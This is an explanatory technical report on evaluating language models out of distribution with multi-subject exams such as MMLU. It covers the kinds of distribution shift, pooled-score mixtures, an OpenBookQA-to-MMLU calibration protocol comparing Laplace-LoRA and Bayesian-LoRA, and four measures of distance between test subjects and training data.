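# Out-of-distribution evaluation on tests made of many different subjects

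## What a multi-subject test contains and what distribution shift means

Out-of-distribution evaluation means testing a machine-learning model on data that differ in kind from its training data, to learn whether its skill is general or depends on patterns specific to the training examples. Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Researchers often test them this way with an exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects and yields one percentage. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). A typical argument is that a new training method does no harm on unfamiliar material because it improved the model on one task and the model's MMLU score held steady. Whether that follows depends on what the exam contains and on what "out of distribution" means.

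### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test to measure how much academic and professional knowledge a model acquires from its training text. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The 57 subjects fall into the humanities, the social sciences, science and mathematics, and a fourth group that includes medicine and business. Some fields are split by level, so high school psychology and professional psychology are separate subjects.

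Two questions in a multi-subject test can have little in common beyond their four lettered options. In one elementary mathematics question, the test-taker chooses the right way to find the number of teams when thirty basketball players split into teams of five. In one professional law question, a man kept awake by a neighbour's party fires a gun through the neighbour's window, aiming to hit only the ceiling, and the ricochet kills a guest. The test-taker chooses the crime of which a court would most likely convict him. The mathematics question takes one step of arithmetic, while the law question requires reading a paragraph of facts and knowing how the law separates murder from manslaughter.

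The subjects also differ greatly in size. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) counted 14,042 questions in the released test set, fewer than the 14,079 given in the original paper. Ten subjects, including abstract algebra and medical genetics, have exactly 100 questions each. Moral scenarios has 895, and professional law, the only subject with more than a thousand, has 1,534. The five largest subjects contain 31% of the questions, and the ten smallest contain 7%. Alzahrani and colleagues report a common score, the share of all 14,042 questions that a model gets right.

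When the test appeared, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, which is close to guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would average about 90% in their own fields. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), leading models now routinely exceed 90%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

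This condition is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a saturated test as one on which the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. Nearly half of the 60 tests they examined qualified. On MMLU, that highest score is probably below 100%. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% in the answer key, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. Near the top of the scale, an extra point may therefore reflect agreement with a faulty key as much as knowledge. MMLU is still useful for checking smaller models and the effects of changes to a model, and researchers still use it for both. According to the *MMLU* reference page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, model reports frequently use the score as a headline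 indicator of general knowledge.

### Broader and harder successors

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the test as *MMLU-Pro*. They merged the 57 subjects into 14 disciplines and removed the 5,886 original questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly. They also added new science and engineering problems and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The new test has 12,032 questions, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) is one recent study that uses all of them.

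*SuperGPQA* (2025) emphasizes breadth, with 26,529 graduate-level questions across 285 subfields, including agriculture and light industry, and at least 50 questions per subfield. The best model in early 2025 scored about 62%. This test is also uneven, with 77% of its questions coming from science, engineering and medicine. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) prioritized difficulty in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They assembled 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects and rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. Only 24% are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of tests for AI systems, includes Humanity's Last Exam and a 15-language version of MMLU with 210,630 questions.

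### Pre-training, fine-tuning and interventions

Language models usually learn in stages. Pre-training is the first stage and uses a very large, general body of text, such as web pages and books. Fine-tuning is a later stage and uses a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand exam questions with their answers. An intervention is any change whose effect someone wants to test, such as a fine-tuning method, a reworded prompt, or a calibration method, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right.

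Hendrycks and colleagues tried two kinds of extra training on professional law. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model at the time, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it reached 32.8%. When they first continued its pre-training on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases and then fine-tuned it, it reached 36.1%, which is 3.3 points higher. Changing the prompt can matter almost as much, without any training. Testers often put five worked examples from the same subject before each question. Alzahrani and colleagues found in 2024 that replacing these with examples from other subjects lowered the scores of most of their eleven models by about two points.

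Researchers now often use MMLU to check the side effects of interventions aimed at something quite different. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions from a dataset of 1,506 opinion-survey items so that its answers would vary as the American public's do. Jo then ran MMLU as an "out-of-task" check on the model's general knowledge.

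### Distributions and how they shift

A distribution gives the probability that a source produces each input together with its correct answer. For exam questions, the source might be a licensing board or a website of practice problems, and each produces some kinds of question often and others never. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this as a joint distribution of X, the input, and Y, its correct answer. A test is in-distribution (ID) if its data come from the same joint distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one.

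A test is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to particular training data. This report calls the training data chosen for the comparison the reference data, and their distribution P_ref. If a researcher splits a bank of bar-exam questions at random, fine-tunes a model on one half and tests it on the other, the test is ID with respect to the fine-tuning data. The same test would be OOD with respect to a fine-tuning set of chemistry problems.

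A joint distribution factors into two parts, and either can move:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the right answer to any given input stays the same. For example, translating a geography question into Swahili changes the text but not which option is correct. Much smaller changes count too. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with four other common symbols, all eleven models they tested, which were open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, lost between 2 and 23 percentage points.

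**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between an input and its right answer. A tax question that omits the year may have one correct answer under last year's statute and another under this year's. Law also varies by place, so *SuperGPQA*'s annotators had to name the country in legal questions where it mattered. An error in the answer key can look like concept shift because the recorded answer disagrees with what a model learned from correct sources, even though the true answer has not changed.

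**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the proportions of groups that appear in both the training and test data. If a model gets 90% of high school psychology questions right and 60% of professional law questions, it scores 84% on a mix of 80% psychology and 20% law. With the proportions reversed, it scores 66%, even though its accuracy on each subject is unchanged. A subject absent from the reference data introduces new inputs, so the shift is at least covariate shift.

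Real tests combine these shifts, and papers do not always distinguish them from difficulty, even though a very hard question can be ID and an easy one OOD. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) uses MMLU-Pro questions with additional wrong options as progressively stronger OOD conditions. The extra options change the input, so there is a covariate shift relative to questions with fewer options. But they also make the question harder for anyone and lower the score from guessing (25% with four options, 10% with ten). A drop in accuracy on these questions could therefore come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

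### The pooled test as a mixture

A subdomain is any part of a test that an analyst treats as having its own distribution, and a subject is a subdomain that the test's authors labelled. Give subject k the distribution P_k and the weight w_k. The pooled test is then a mixture:

$$P_{\text{test}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k P_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1.$$

Drawing a question from the pool means picking subject k with probability w_k and then picking a question from P_k. MMLU has K = 57 subjects, and in its question-by-question score w_k is the subject's share of the questions, which is 0.109 for professional law and 0.007 for abstract algebra. Other weights are possible, such as 1/57 for every subject.

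Now let A_k(f) be the probability that model f correctly answers a question from subject k. Since every question belongs to exactly one subject, the pooled accuracy is the same weighted sum:

$$A_{\text{test}}(f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_k(f).$$

Suppose an intervention turns model f₀ into f₁. The questions and the weights stay fixed, so one sum can be subtracted from the other term by term:

$$\Delta_{\text{test}}=A_{\text{test}}(f_1)-A_{\text{test}}(f_0)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=A_k(f_1)-A_k(f_0).$$

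A pooled score can hide large changes in individual subjects. If the intervention makes the model lose 77 correct answers in professional law, a drop of five points there, and gain 77 across the ten smallest subjects, a rise of 7.7 points in those, the pooled score stays the same. If accuracy in medical genetics falls from 90% to 25%, the level of blind guessing, and nothing else changes, the pooled score falls by less than half a point, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

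Distribution shift also varies by subject. Fine-tuning a model on a random half of the bank of medical practice questions that supplied MMLU's professional medicine questions would make that subject ID with respect to the fine-tuning data. Professional medicine has 272 questions, about 2% of the test. Abstract algebra would be OOD by any standard, and nutrition and anatomy would lie somewhere between, at distances that would have to be measured. The pooled distribution would still differ from P_ref, so MMLU as a whole would be OOD even though professional medicine would not.

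The strict definition is awkward to apply when the reference data are themselves a mixture. If the fine-tuning set is half medicine and half law, professional medicine counts as OOD because its distribution differs from that of the whole set, even though half the set consists of questions just like it. Subpopulation shift is a more informative description of this case, since the test questions all come from one group that the fine-tuning set already contains. The same problem arises on a far larger scale with a pre-training corpus, which mixes countless sources.

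A claim that a model holds up on OOD data, when it rests on a multi-subject test, therefore needs to state what data the test is OOD from, how far each subject is from that data, and what the effect is in each subject. In Jo's experiment, the reference data could be the survey items or Llama's pre-training corpus, and a given subject may be OOD from one but not the other. High school government and politics is presumably closer to the survey items than abstract algebra is, although both subjects use lettered options, as the survey does. The effect of the fine-tuning is 57 changes in accuracy, one per subject, which a pooled score combines into a single number.

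## Choosing the training data with which the test is compared

Jo's experiment with opinion-survey questions can support two claims, depending on the reference data. If the reference is the survey items, a steady MMLU score means that the fine-tuning had few side effects outside the survey. If the reference is Llama's pre-training corpus, the same score means that the model retained what it learned in pre-training. Neither claim implies that the model can handle material that was not in its training data. The choice of reference data therefore comes before any measurement and depends on which stage of training the claim is about.

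### Where a shift can lie

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on how language-processing systems generalise and classified the 619 experiments in them. One part of their taxonomy is the "locus" of a shift, meaning the two datasets between which it lies. It follows the stages through which a model passes:

$$\theta_0 \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{pre-training data}\ }\; \hat\theta \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{fine-tuning data}\ }\; \theta^* \;\longrightarrow\; \text{test}.$$

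Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They are θ₀ at the start, θ̂ after pre-training, and θ* at the time of the test.

In a train-test study, a researcher trains a model on one dataset, without any pre-training, and tests it on a different one. All the model's knowledge comes from the reference data, so the score measures how well training on that data generalizes to the test. The researcher can draw conclusions about a single trained model or, by training and comparing several, about a training procedure. This design suits MMLU badly because a model without broad pre-training would probably score close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

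A finetune train-test study fine-tunes a pre-trained model on one dataset and tests it on another. The test is compared with the fine-tuning data, and the study measures whether the benefits or damage from fine-tuning extend beyond those examples. It cannot establish where the model learned the facts that the test requires, since the model may have learned most of them during pre-training.

In a pretrain-train study, the shift lies between the pre-training data and the fine-tuning data, and the test is a random held-out part of the fine-tuning data. This design compares starting points for fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues' law experiment is close to this design because the gain they found is evidence about the effect of extra pre-training on case summaries.

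A pretrain-test study gives the test directly to the pre-trained model, with at most a few worked examples in the prompt. Headline MMLU scores mostly come from this design, or from a similar one in which the model has also had general training in following instructions. Such a score is evidence of generalisation from the pre-training corpus only if someone has established that the test differs from the corpus. Hupkes and colleagues note that an experimenter can also choose test data that match the pre-training data, to check whether fine-tuning made the model forget. Jo's check is of this kind if the test is compared with the pre-training corpus.

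A fifth category, "multiple loci", covers studies that examine shifts at two stages, for instance by comparing several pre-trained models and testing each on data unlike its fine-tuning set. Most of the 619 experiments had a train-test or finetune train-test locus.

The taxonomy also records the type of shift, such as covariate shift or concept shift (which Hupkes and colleagues call label shift). The review uses the label "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers claimed to test generalisation without checking how the test related to the training data or citing earlier work that had. Some of these researchers had no access to the training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, includes several tasks designed to measure generalisation, but its creators tested models trained on unpublished data. Other researchers had the data but published no extensive analysis, or considered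 the shift plausible on general linguistic grounds.

Assumed shifts had become more common in the five years before the review, mostly in pretrain-test studies. Hupkes and colleagues suspected that the cause was the growing use of very large, general and often unpublished corpora, and they called the trend a move in the wrong direction. An assumed shift may be real, but such a study shows only that the model scored well on the test. That the test is out of distribution remains a hypothesis. Fine-tuning data are much easier to check, because a researcher can read a few thousand questions and compare them with the test. This is a practical reason to prefer them as the reference when the claim concerns fine-tuning.

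### From OpenBookQA to MMLU

A common protocol of this kind comes from Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. They wanted to correct the overconfidence of models fine-tuned on small datasets, which often assign very high probability to wrong answers, and they wanted the correction to also work on data from domains outside the fine-tuning set.

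Laplace-LoRA builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA leaves a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W₀ + BA. For LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, this means training about six million numbers. Ordinary LoRA ends with one best value for each number. After training, Laplace-LoRA treats these values as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, which is wide in the directions where the training data constrain the weights only loosely, and averages the model's answer probabilities over it. If plausible versions of the model give different answers to a question, the averaged confidence falls. Accuracy should change little because the centre does not move.

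The measure of success is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence, the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, and compares the average confidence in each bin G_m with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|G_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(G_m)-\text{conf}(G_m)\,\bigr|.$$

If a model is 90% confident on a hundred questions and answers 60 of them correctly, its calibration error on those questions is 30 percentage points.

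The protocol has four steps:

1. Fine-tune LLaMA2-7B with LoRA on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science with nearly 5,000 training examples. Each prompt lists four lettered options, and training raises the probability of the correct letter.
2. Choose a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues report results for two. One is the copy after 5,000 steps of four questions each, or about four passes through the data. For the other, they set aside 20% of the training questions for validation and took the copy with the highest accuracy on them.
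3. Apply Laplace-LoRA, and run several rival methods for comparison.
4. Test on held-out OpenBookQA questions, which are ID with respect to the fine-tuning data, and then on six other sets. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, represent a "smaller" shift. Four groups of MMLU subjects represent a "larger" one.

The MMLU groups cover 15 of the 57 subjects. Computer science has four, including machine learning and computer security. Law has three, and health has seven, including nutrition and virology. Engineering has only electrical engineering.

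Each cell below gives the result for standard fine-tuning before the arrow and for Laplace-LoRA after it. Accuracy is in per cent and calibration error in percentage points.

| Test set | Accuracy, 5,000 steps | Calibration error, 5,000 steps | Accuracy, best validation | Calibration error, best validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (ID) | 78.7 → 78.9 | 16.1 → 6.4 | 77.7 → 78.1 | 9.8 → 3.5 |
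| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 → 69.2 | 22.2 → 8.8 | 68.0 → 67.8 | 12.2 → 5.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 → 78.5 | 15.8 → 6.2 | 76.7 → 76.7 | 8.6 → 3.1 |
| Computer science | 42.0 → 45.1 | 34.2 → 15.8 | 43.5 → 44.1 | 22.0 → 14.5 |
| Engineering | 41.2 → 39.1 | 38.4 → 25.5 | 44.4 → 45.8 | 20.7 → 12.8 |
| Law | 37.4 → 37.3 | 35.2 → 24.7 | 37.4 → 37.2 | 28.4 → 23.9 |
| Health | 48.3 → 49.1 | 34.2 → 17.9 | 47.7 → 46.6 | 23.2 → 17.6 |

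Calibration error falls in every group at both checkpoints, but least in law. After 5,000 steps of standard fine-tuning, the model answers 37.4% of the law questions correctly, with a calibration error of 35.2 points. If the model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 73%. Laplace-LoRA lowers that to about 62%, which is still far too high for a model that answers little more than a third of the questions correctly.

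Accuracy does not rise in every group. In engineering it falls by 2.1 points at one checkpoint and rises by 1.4 at the other, and accuracy in health moves the opposite way each time. These changes are probably noise, because the standard deviation for standard fine-tuning after 5,000 steps is 3.2 points in computer science and 2.0 in engineering, about as large as the differences. For Laplace-LoRA, the standard deviation is 0.0 on every shifted set, which suggests that it was run only once. Overall, the method improves calibration in all the groups but has no clear effect on accuracy.

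The ranking of methods is less stable. Yang and colleagues also tried a reduced version of Laplace-LoRA that covers only the adapter weights in the model's output layer. At the best-validation checkpoint, the full method has the lower calibration error on OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, but the reduced version has the lower error in all four MMLU groups. In law, its error is 15.7 points, against 23.9 for the full method. After 5,000 steps, the full method has the lower error on every test. The shifted tests therefore add information, since OpenBookQA alone would favor the full method at both checkpoints.

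### The same protocol in 2026

The protocol is still in use. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reuses the test sets and the division into small and large shifts. Its method learns a distribution over the adapter weights during fine-tuning, whereas Laplace-LoRA estimates one afterwards.

Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy of nine methods on five of the six shifted sets. On the sixth, engineering, it came second to last, with 37.5% against 41.2% for standard fine-tuning. Its calibration error was the lowest in computer science (11.1), law (16.5) and health (12.9), but Laplace-LoRA's was lower on both ARC sets and in engineering. Lin and colleagues conclude that corrections applied after training work well when the test resembles the data used for calibration, and that training with uncertainty from the start is more robust when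 the mismatch is large.

Their baselines for standard fine-tuning need care because they exactly match figures that Yang and colleagues report for two different checkpoints. The OpenBookQA figures match the best-validation checkpoint, and those for the shifted test sets match the 5,000-step checkpoint. Calibration error therefore appears to rise from 9.8 points on OpenBookQA to 38.4 on engineering. With the checkpoint held fixed, it rises from 9.8 to 20.7 at the best-validation checkpoint and from 16.1 to 38.4 at the 5,000-step checkpoint.

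The mixture also affects the comparison between methods. When the baseline is standard fine-tuning at the best-validation checkpoint, Bayesian-LoRA's advantage in engineering shrinks to almost nothing (20.4 against 20.7), though it still roughly halves the error in computer science. Lin and colleagues also attached their adapters to a different set of layers and trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence on its own. If the baseline figures do come from the earlier runs, the rows differ in more than the method.

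### Weaknesses of the protocol

Yang and colleagues ordered the shifts by judgement. They chose ARC for the smaller shift because its questions resemble OpenBookQA's, and they did not measure the distance from OpenBookQA to any of the six sets. The MMLU groups almost certainly differ from OpenBookQA, since researchers commonly treat a change of domain as a covariate shift. But the size of that difference is assumed, as is the claim that all four groups differ more than ARC does. MMLU's health group includes nutrition and anatomy, which are plausibly closer to elementary science than professional law is, yet the law and health groups have the same label.

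Accuracy cannot show which shifts are larger, because it also depends on difficulty. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are two parts of one collection, and standard fine-tuning scores about ten points lower on the harder part. Difficulty must also explain some of the much larger drop on MMLU, and errors in MMLU's answer key may explain some of the drop in health. All these properties change together because the protocol uses existing datasets. Hupkes and colleagues call such a shift "naturally occurring" and point out that the experimenter has no direct control over what varies. This weakens the conclusion about small and large shifts in *Bayesian-LoRA*, since the sets labelled as large shifts are also the hard ones.

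The training and test questions have almost the same format. OpenBookQA, ARC and MMLU all use questions with lettered options, and Yang and colleagues removed the few ARC questions that had three or five options rather than four. Fine-tuning on OpenBookQA teaches the model some science, but it also trains it to answer with a single letter and with high confidence, which applies to every test in the protocol. The results therefore measure performance on new topics in a familiar format, not on open-ended questions or even after small changes of layout, such as the replaced letters in Alzahrani and colleagues' experiment.

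The engineering group is a single subject with 145 questions, so the 3.7-point gap between Bayesian-LoRA and standard fine-tuning amounts to about five questions, well within sampling error. That gap is not reliable evidence that a method fails or succeeds on engineering. In the law group, professional law has so many questions that it dominates the group's score if every question counts equally.

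The most serious objection is that LLaMA2-7B's pre-training had already covered all of these subjects widely. After fine-tuning on elementary science, the model answers about 48% of the health questions correctly, nearly twice the rate of guessing, and a few thousand school science questions could hardly have taught it clinical medicine. The health questions may be quite ordinary relative to the pre-training corpus, and this experiment doesn't show whether they are farther from it than the ARC questions are. (Whether the corpus contained the test questions themselves needs separate evidence.) It would therefore be wrong to claim that the model generalises from elementary science to medicine, because its medical knowledge came from somewhere else.

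### The best defence

The protocol was never meant to support that claim. Yang and colleagues define the shift relative to the fine-tuning dataset. That shift is real even if the model was pre-trained on a wide range of text, because a set of elementary science questions contains no problems in professional law. Hupkes and colleagues make a similar point about models fine-tuned on some tasks and tested on others. Experimenters cannot control the pre-training corpus, but they can inspect how the fine-tuning data relates to the test.

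Standard fine-tuning and Laplace-LoRA start from the same θ̂, so both benefit if LLaMA2-7B's pre-training data included a lot of medicine. Any difference between them in the health group must therefore come from what happened after pre-training. This strongly supports the finding that calibration improves in every group at both checkpoints.

Comparing methods on the same base model does not completely cancel out the effect of what that model already knew. A calibration method can only remove overconfidence that exists, so after 5,000 steps it could remove at most 15.8 points on ARC-Easy and 35.2 in law. Those limits depend partly on how much the model already knew about each subject. The protocol can therefore support the claim that one method beats another on this base model, but it gives weaker support to claims about how the advantage grows with distance from the training data, or about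 base models pretrained on different data.

Yang and colleagues report results on the shifted sets only for fine-tuned models. With scores for LLaMA2-7B before fine-tuning, readers could tell whether training on elementary science had made the model worse at law or more overconfident about it, and how much of any such harm Laplace-LoRA undid. Hupkes and colleagues note that this comparison is easy to make for models fine-tuned on some tasks and tested on others, yet few studies make it.

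### Stating the claim completely

Much of the confusion comes from statements such as "the method is robust on OOD data", which do not identify the reference data. Hupkes and colleagues propose an "evaluation card", a small form for recording the motivation, the type of generalisation, and the type, source and locus of the shift. For the OpenBookQA protocol, the entries would be a practical motivation, generalisation across domains, a naturally occurring covariate shift, and a finetune train-test locus. The card is a good start, but it has no place for the properties that stay the same, which in this protocol include the answer format.

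A complete claim names the reference data and the stage of training at which the model met them. It also describes what differs between those data and the test, and what does not. The result should follow for each group separately, with the comparison that produced it. For the health group after 5,000 steps, such a claim could read:

MMLU's seven health subjects are out-of-distribution relative to the data used to fine-tune LLaMA2-7B (OpenBookQA), not relative to its pre-training corpus. They differ from OpenBookQA in topic, difficulty and source, but share its language, English, and its four-option format. On these subjects, Laplace-LoRA lowered calibration error to 17.9 points, from 34.2 with standard fine-tuning of the same base model, with no clear change in accuracy.

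## Dividing the test and measuring how far each part lies from the training data

The OpenBookQA protocol relies on judgements about which subjects belong together and which lie far from the training data. An evaluator can check such judgements by dividing the test into parts and measuring the distance from the reference data to each part. If a part is badly chosen, its average distance may not describe any of the questions in it.

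### Ways to divide a test

Most evaluators divide a test by subject label, which takes no extra work. The test's creators chose the labels before the evaluator had any results, so nobody can suspect the evaluator of choosing the divisions to suit a conclusion, and studies that use the same labels are easy to compare. However, the labels group questions by topic, and training may change a skill that only some questions on a topic require. A chemistry exam can include questions about the symbol of an element, which require only recall, and questions about the acidity of a solution, which require a calculation. If an intervention improves a model's arithmetic but damages its memory for facts, the two effects may cancel out and leave its chemistry score unchanged.

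Dividing the test by skill puts calculation questions from chemistry, physics and accounting in one part and recall questions in another. This suits interventions aimed at reasoning, such as fine-tuning on worked solutions to mathematics problems. But someone has to label every question, and many need both skills. Two people should independently label a sample of the questions, and the evaluator should publish how often they agree.

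A third way to divide the test is by answer format, because a change of format can be a larger shift than a change of topic. Humanity's Last Exam mixes formats, so it is easy to divide this way. MMLU uses a single format, so an evaluator would need finer features, such as question length or negative wording ("which of the following is not...").

Dividing the test by difficulty helps check whether a low score on distant subjects only reflects harder questions. The measure of difficulty must come from outside the models under comparison, for instance from human pass rates or separate pilot models. Using the baseline model's own errors makes chance variation look like a real effect. Suppose a model picks its answers partly at random and has an even chance of getting each of 200 questions right. In one run it gets 100 right and 100 wrong. In a second run it will get about half of each group right,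 although the model has not changed. An evaluator who had labelled the first run's errors "hard" and the other questions "easy" would report a gain of about 50 points on hard questions and a loss of about 50 on easy ones.

Combining two divisions leaves fewer questions in each part. Splitting each of MMLU's 57 subjects into recall and calculation gives 114 parts with an average of 123 questions, and far fewer in the small subjects. Picking the division that matches the claim and using a second one only as a check is usually better.

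Some questions belong to several subjects at once. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,598 sessions of linked science questions, each combining one to four of 20 domains. Designing a material, for example, may draw on analytical chemistry, solid-state physics and cost assessment. Every question has a target mixture, which is a set of weights, adding up to one, for how much the question should rely on each domain. Three language models independently judged each generated question's actual mixture, and the pipeline regenerated questions that missed the target. Task type is a separate label with four values (multiple choice, factual recall, step-by-step reasoning and code), so topic and skill can vary independently.

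Scores fell as domains were added. Accuracy, judged by meaning and not by exact wording, was 37.1% on single-domain sessions and 26.8% on those with four domains. If an evaluator files a mixed question under its main subject, that subject's score will also reflect the difficulty of combining fields. One alternative is to share the question out. If question i has weight m_ik in subject k, and c_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

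$$A_k=\frac{\sum_i m_{ik}\,c_i}{\sum_i m_{ik}},\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_{ik}.$$

With these definitions, the pooled accuracy is still the weighted sum of the subject accuracies. But when mixed questions are common, putting them in a separate part gives results that are easier to interpret than counting fractions of a correct answer.

Evaluators should write down how they will divide the test before seeing any results. If an intervention has no effect and chance raises the scores on about half of MMLU's subjects, someone who looks at the scores first can probably find a dozen subjects that rose and a plausible name for them, such as "applied subjects". The written plan should also list the parts that the evaluation leaves out and set any boundary between "near" and "far". Searching a model's errors for weak spots is legitimate, but evaluators need new questions to confirm what they find.

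### Four measures of distance

All four measures compare the questions in one part of the test, T_k, with the items in the reference data, R. Both sets should first be formatted with the same template, so that a stray line break or a different way of lettering the options does not count as distance.

The simplest measure is word-sequence overlap. Let G_n(x) be the set of n-word sequences in question x, and G_n(R) the set of all such sequences in the reference data. The overlap is

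$$o_n(x)=\frac{|G_n(x)\cap G_n(R)|}{|G_n(x)|}.$$

A 30-word question contains 26 five-word sequences. If 13 of them occur somewhere in the reference data, the overlap is 0.5. Subtracting the average overlap of a part's questions from one gives that part's distance from the reference data. Matching single words compares vocabulary, while matching long sequences mostly detects copied passages. The measure misses paraphrases, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have no word in common. It also counts stock phrases such as "which of the following" as similarity, so the evaluator should remove them first.

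A related approach compares how often each word occurs. *Zero-Shot Learning in Named-Entity Recognition with External Knowledge* (2021) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

where P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of word w in the two collections. It becomes infinite if a word in the first collection never occurs in the second. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each collection with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

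$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Embeddings deal better with paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each test question, the evaluator finds the most similar reference item and then averages:

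$$d_{\mathrm{NN}}(T_k,R)=1-\frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{x\in T_k}\max_{r\in R}\cos\bigl(E(x),E(r)\bigr).$$

A version that needs less computation averages the embeddings in each collection and compares the two averages, called centroids. Gong and colleagues did this to choose domains that plausibly belong together. Centroids work poorly when the reference data is mixed. If the fine-tuning set is half medicine and half law, its centroid lies between the two fields, so professional medicine seems fairly distant. The nearest-neighbour measure correctly places it close, because the set contains many similar questions. However, a larger reference set offers more chances of a close match, so two reference sets should be cut to the same size before they are compared.

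Embeddings can miss small differences in wording that reverse an answer, such as "increases" instead of "decreases". The test material may also be unfamiliar to the model that computes the embeddings. In *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) used cosine similarity to choose worked examples for medical images. The choices were poor, and they attributed this to an image encoder that often classified such images barely better than guessing.

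The third measure uses a classifier, a model trained to tell the two collections apart:

1. Take equal numbers of reference items and test questions, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Train the classifier on half of them, using only the inputs.
3. Find its error rate e on the other half.
4. Compute the proxy A-distance,

$$d_A=2(1-2e).$$

If the classifier does no better than chance, e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. An error rate of 0.1 gives a distance of 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2.

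The classifier needs equal numbers of questions from the training data and the test subject. OpenBookQA has nearly 5,000 training questions and abstract algebra has 100, so with all of them included, a classifier that always answers "OpenBookQA" would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The apparent distance would be 1.92, even though the classifier had learned nothing. Distances for small subjects are also imprecise. With 50 held-out questions from each side and an error rate of 0.1, the 95% interval for the distance runs from roughly 1.4 to 1.8.

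The classifier will use any difference between the two sets of questions, even an irrelevant one. OpenBookQA questions are short and many law questions are paragraphs long, so length alone might separate them almost perfectly. When every subject's distance is close to 2, the measure no longer ranks the subjects. Matching the lengths, or giving a simple classifier only the embeddings, makes the distances more informative.

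Perplexity, the fourth measure, expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of m tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Bigr).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. When the reference data are a fine-tuning set, the evaluator can train a copy of the base model on them and measure how much this lowers the log-perplexity of each subject. The drop should be largest for subjects close to the reference data. When the reference data are a private pre-training corpus, the model's own perplexity on each subject is a rough substitute for comparing the subject with the corpus directly.

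Perplexity reflects a text's style as well as its familiarity. A murder case described in plain English may have low perplexity even if it is hard to decide. A long chemical name raises the perplexity of a question even if the question is easy.

None of the four measures can detect concept shift, because they compare only inputs. If the same tax question appears in both collections and the law has changed in between, the overlap and the cosine are both 1, the classifier cannot tell the two copies apart, and the perplexity is identical. Adding the recorded answer to the text helps little, since one changed letter hardly changes the embedding of a whole paragraph. For subjects such as law, someone has to check a sample of answers against the sources that applied when each collection was made.

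### How well distance predicts a loss

Older studies differ on how well distance predicts performance. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures across 130 pairings of training and test domains, in sentiment analysis and two word-labelling tasks. Measures based on contextual embeddings best predicted the loss in performance, but word-frequency measures were still reliable. In the 2021 study of named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and the like), Kullback-Leibler divergence explained only 19% of the variation in performance between pairs of domains.

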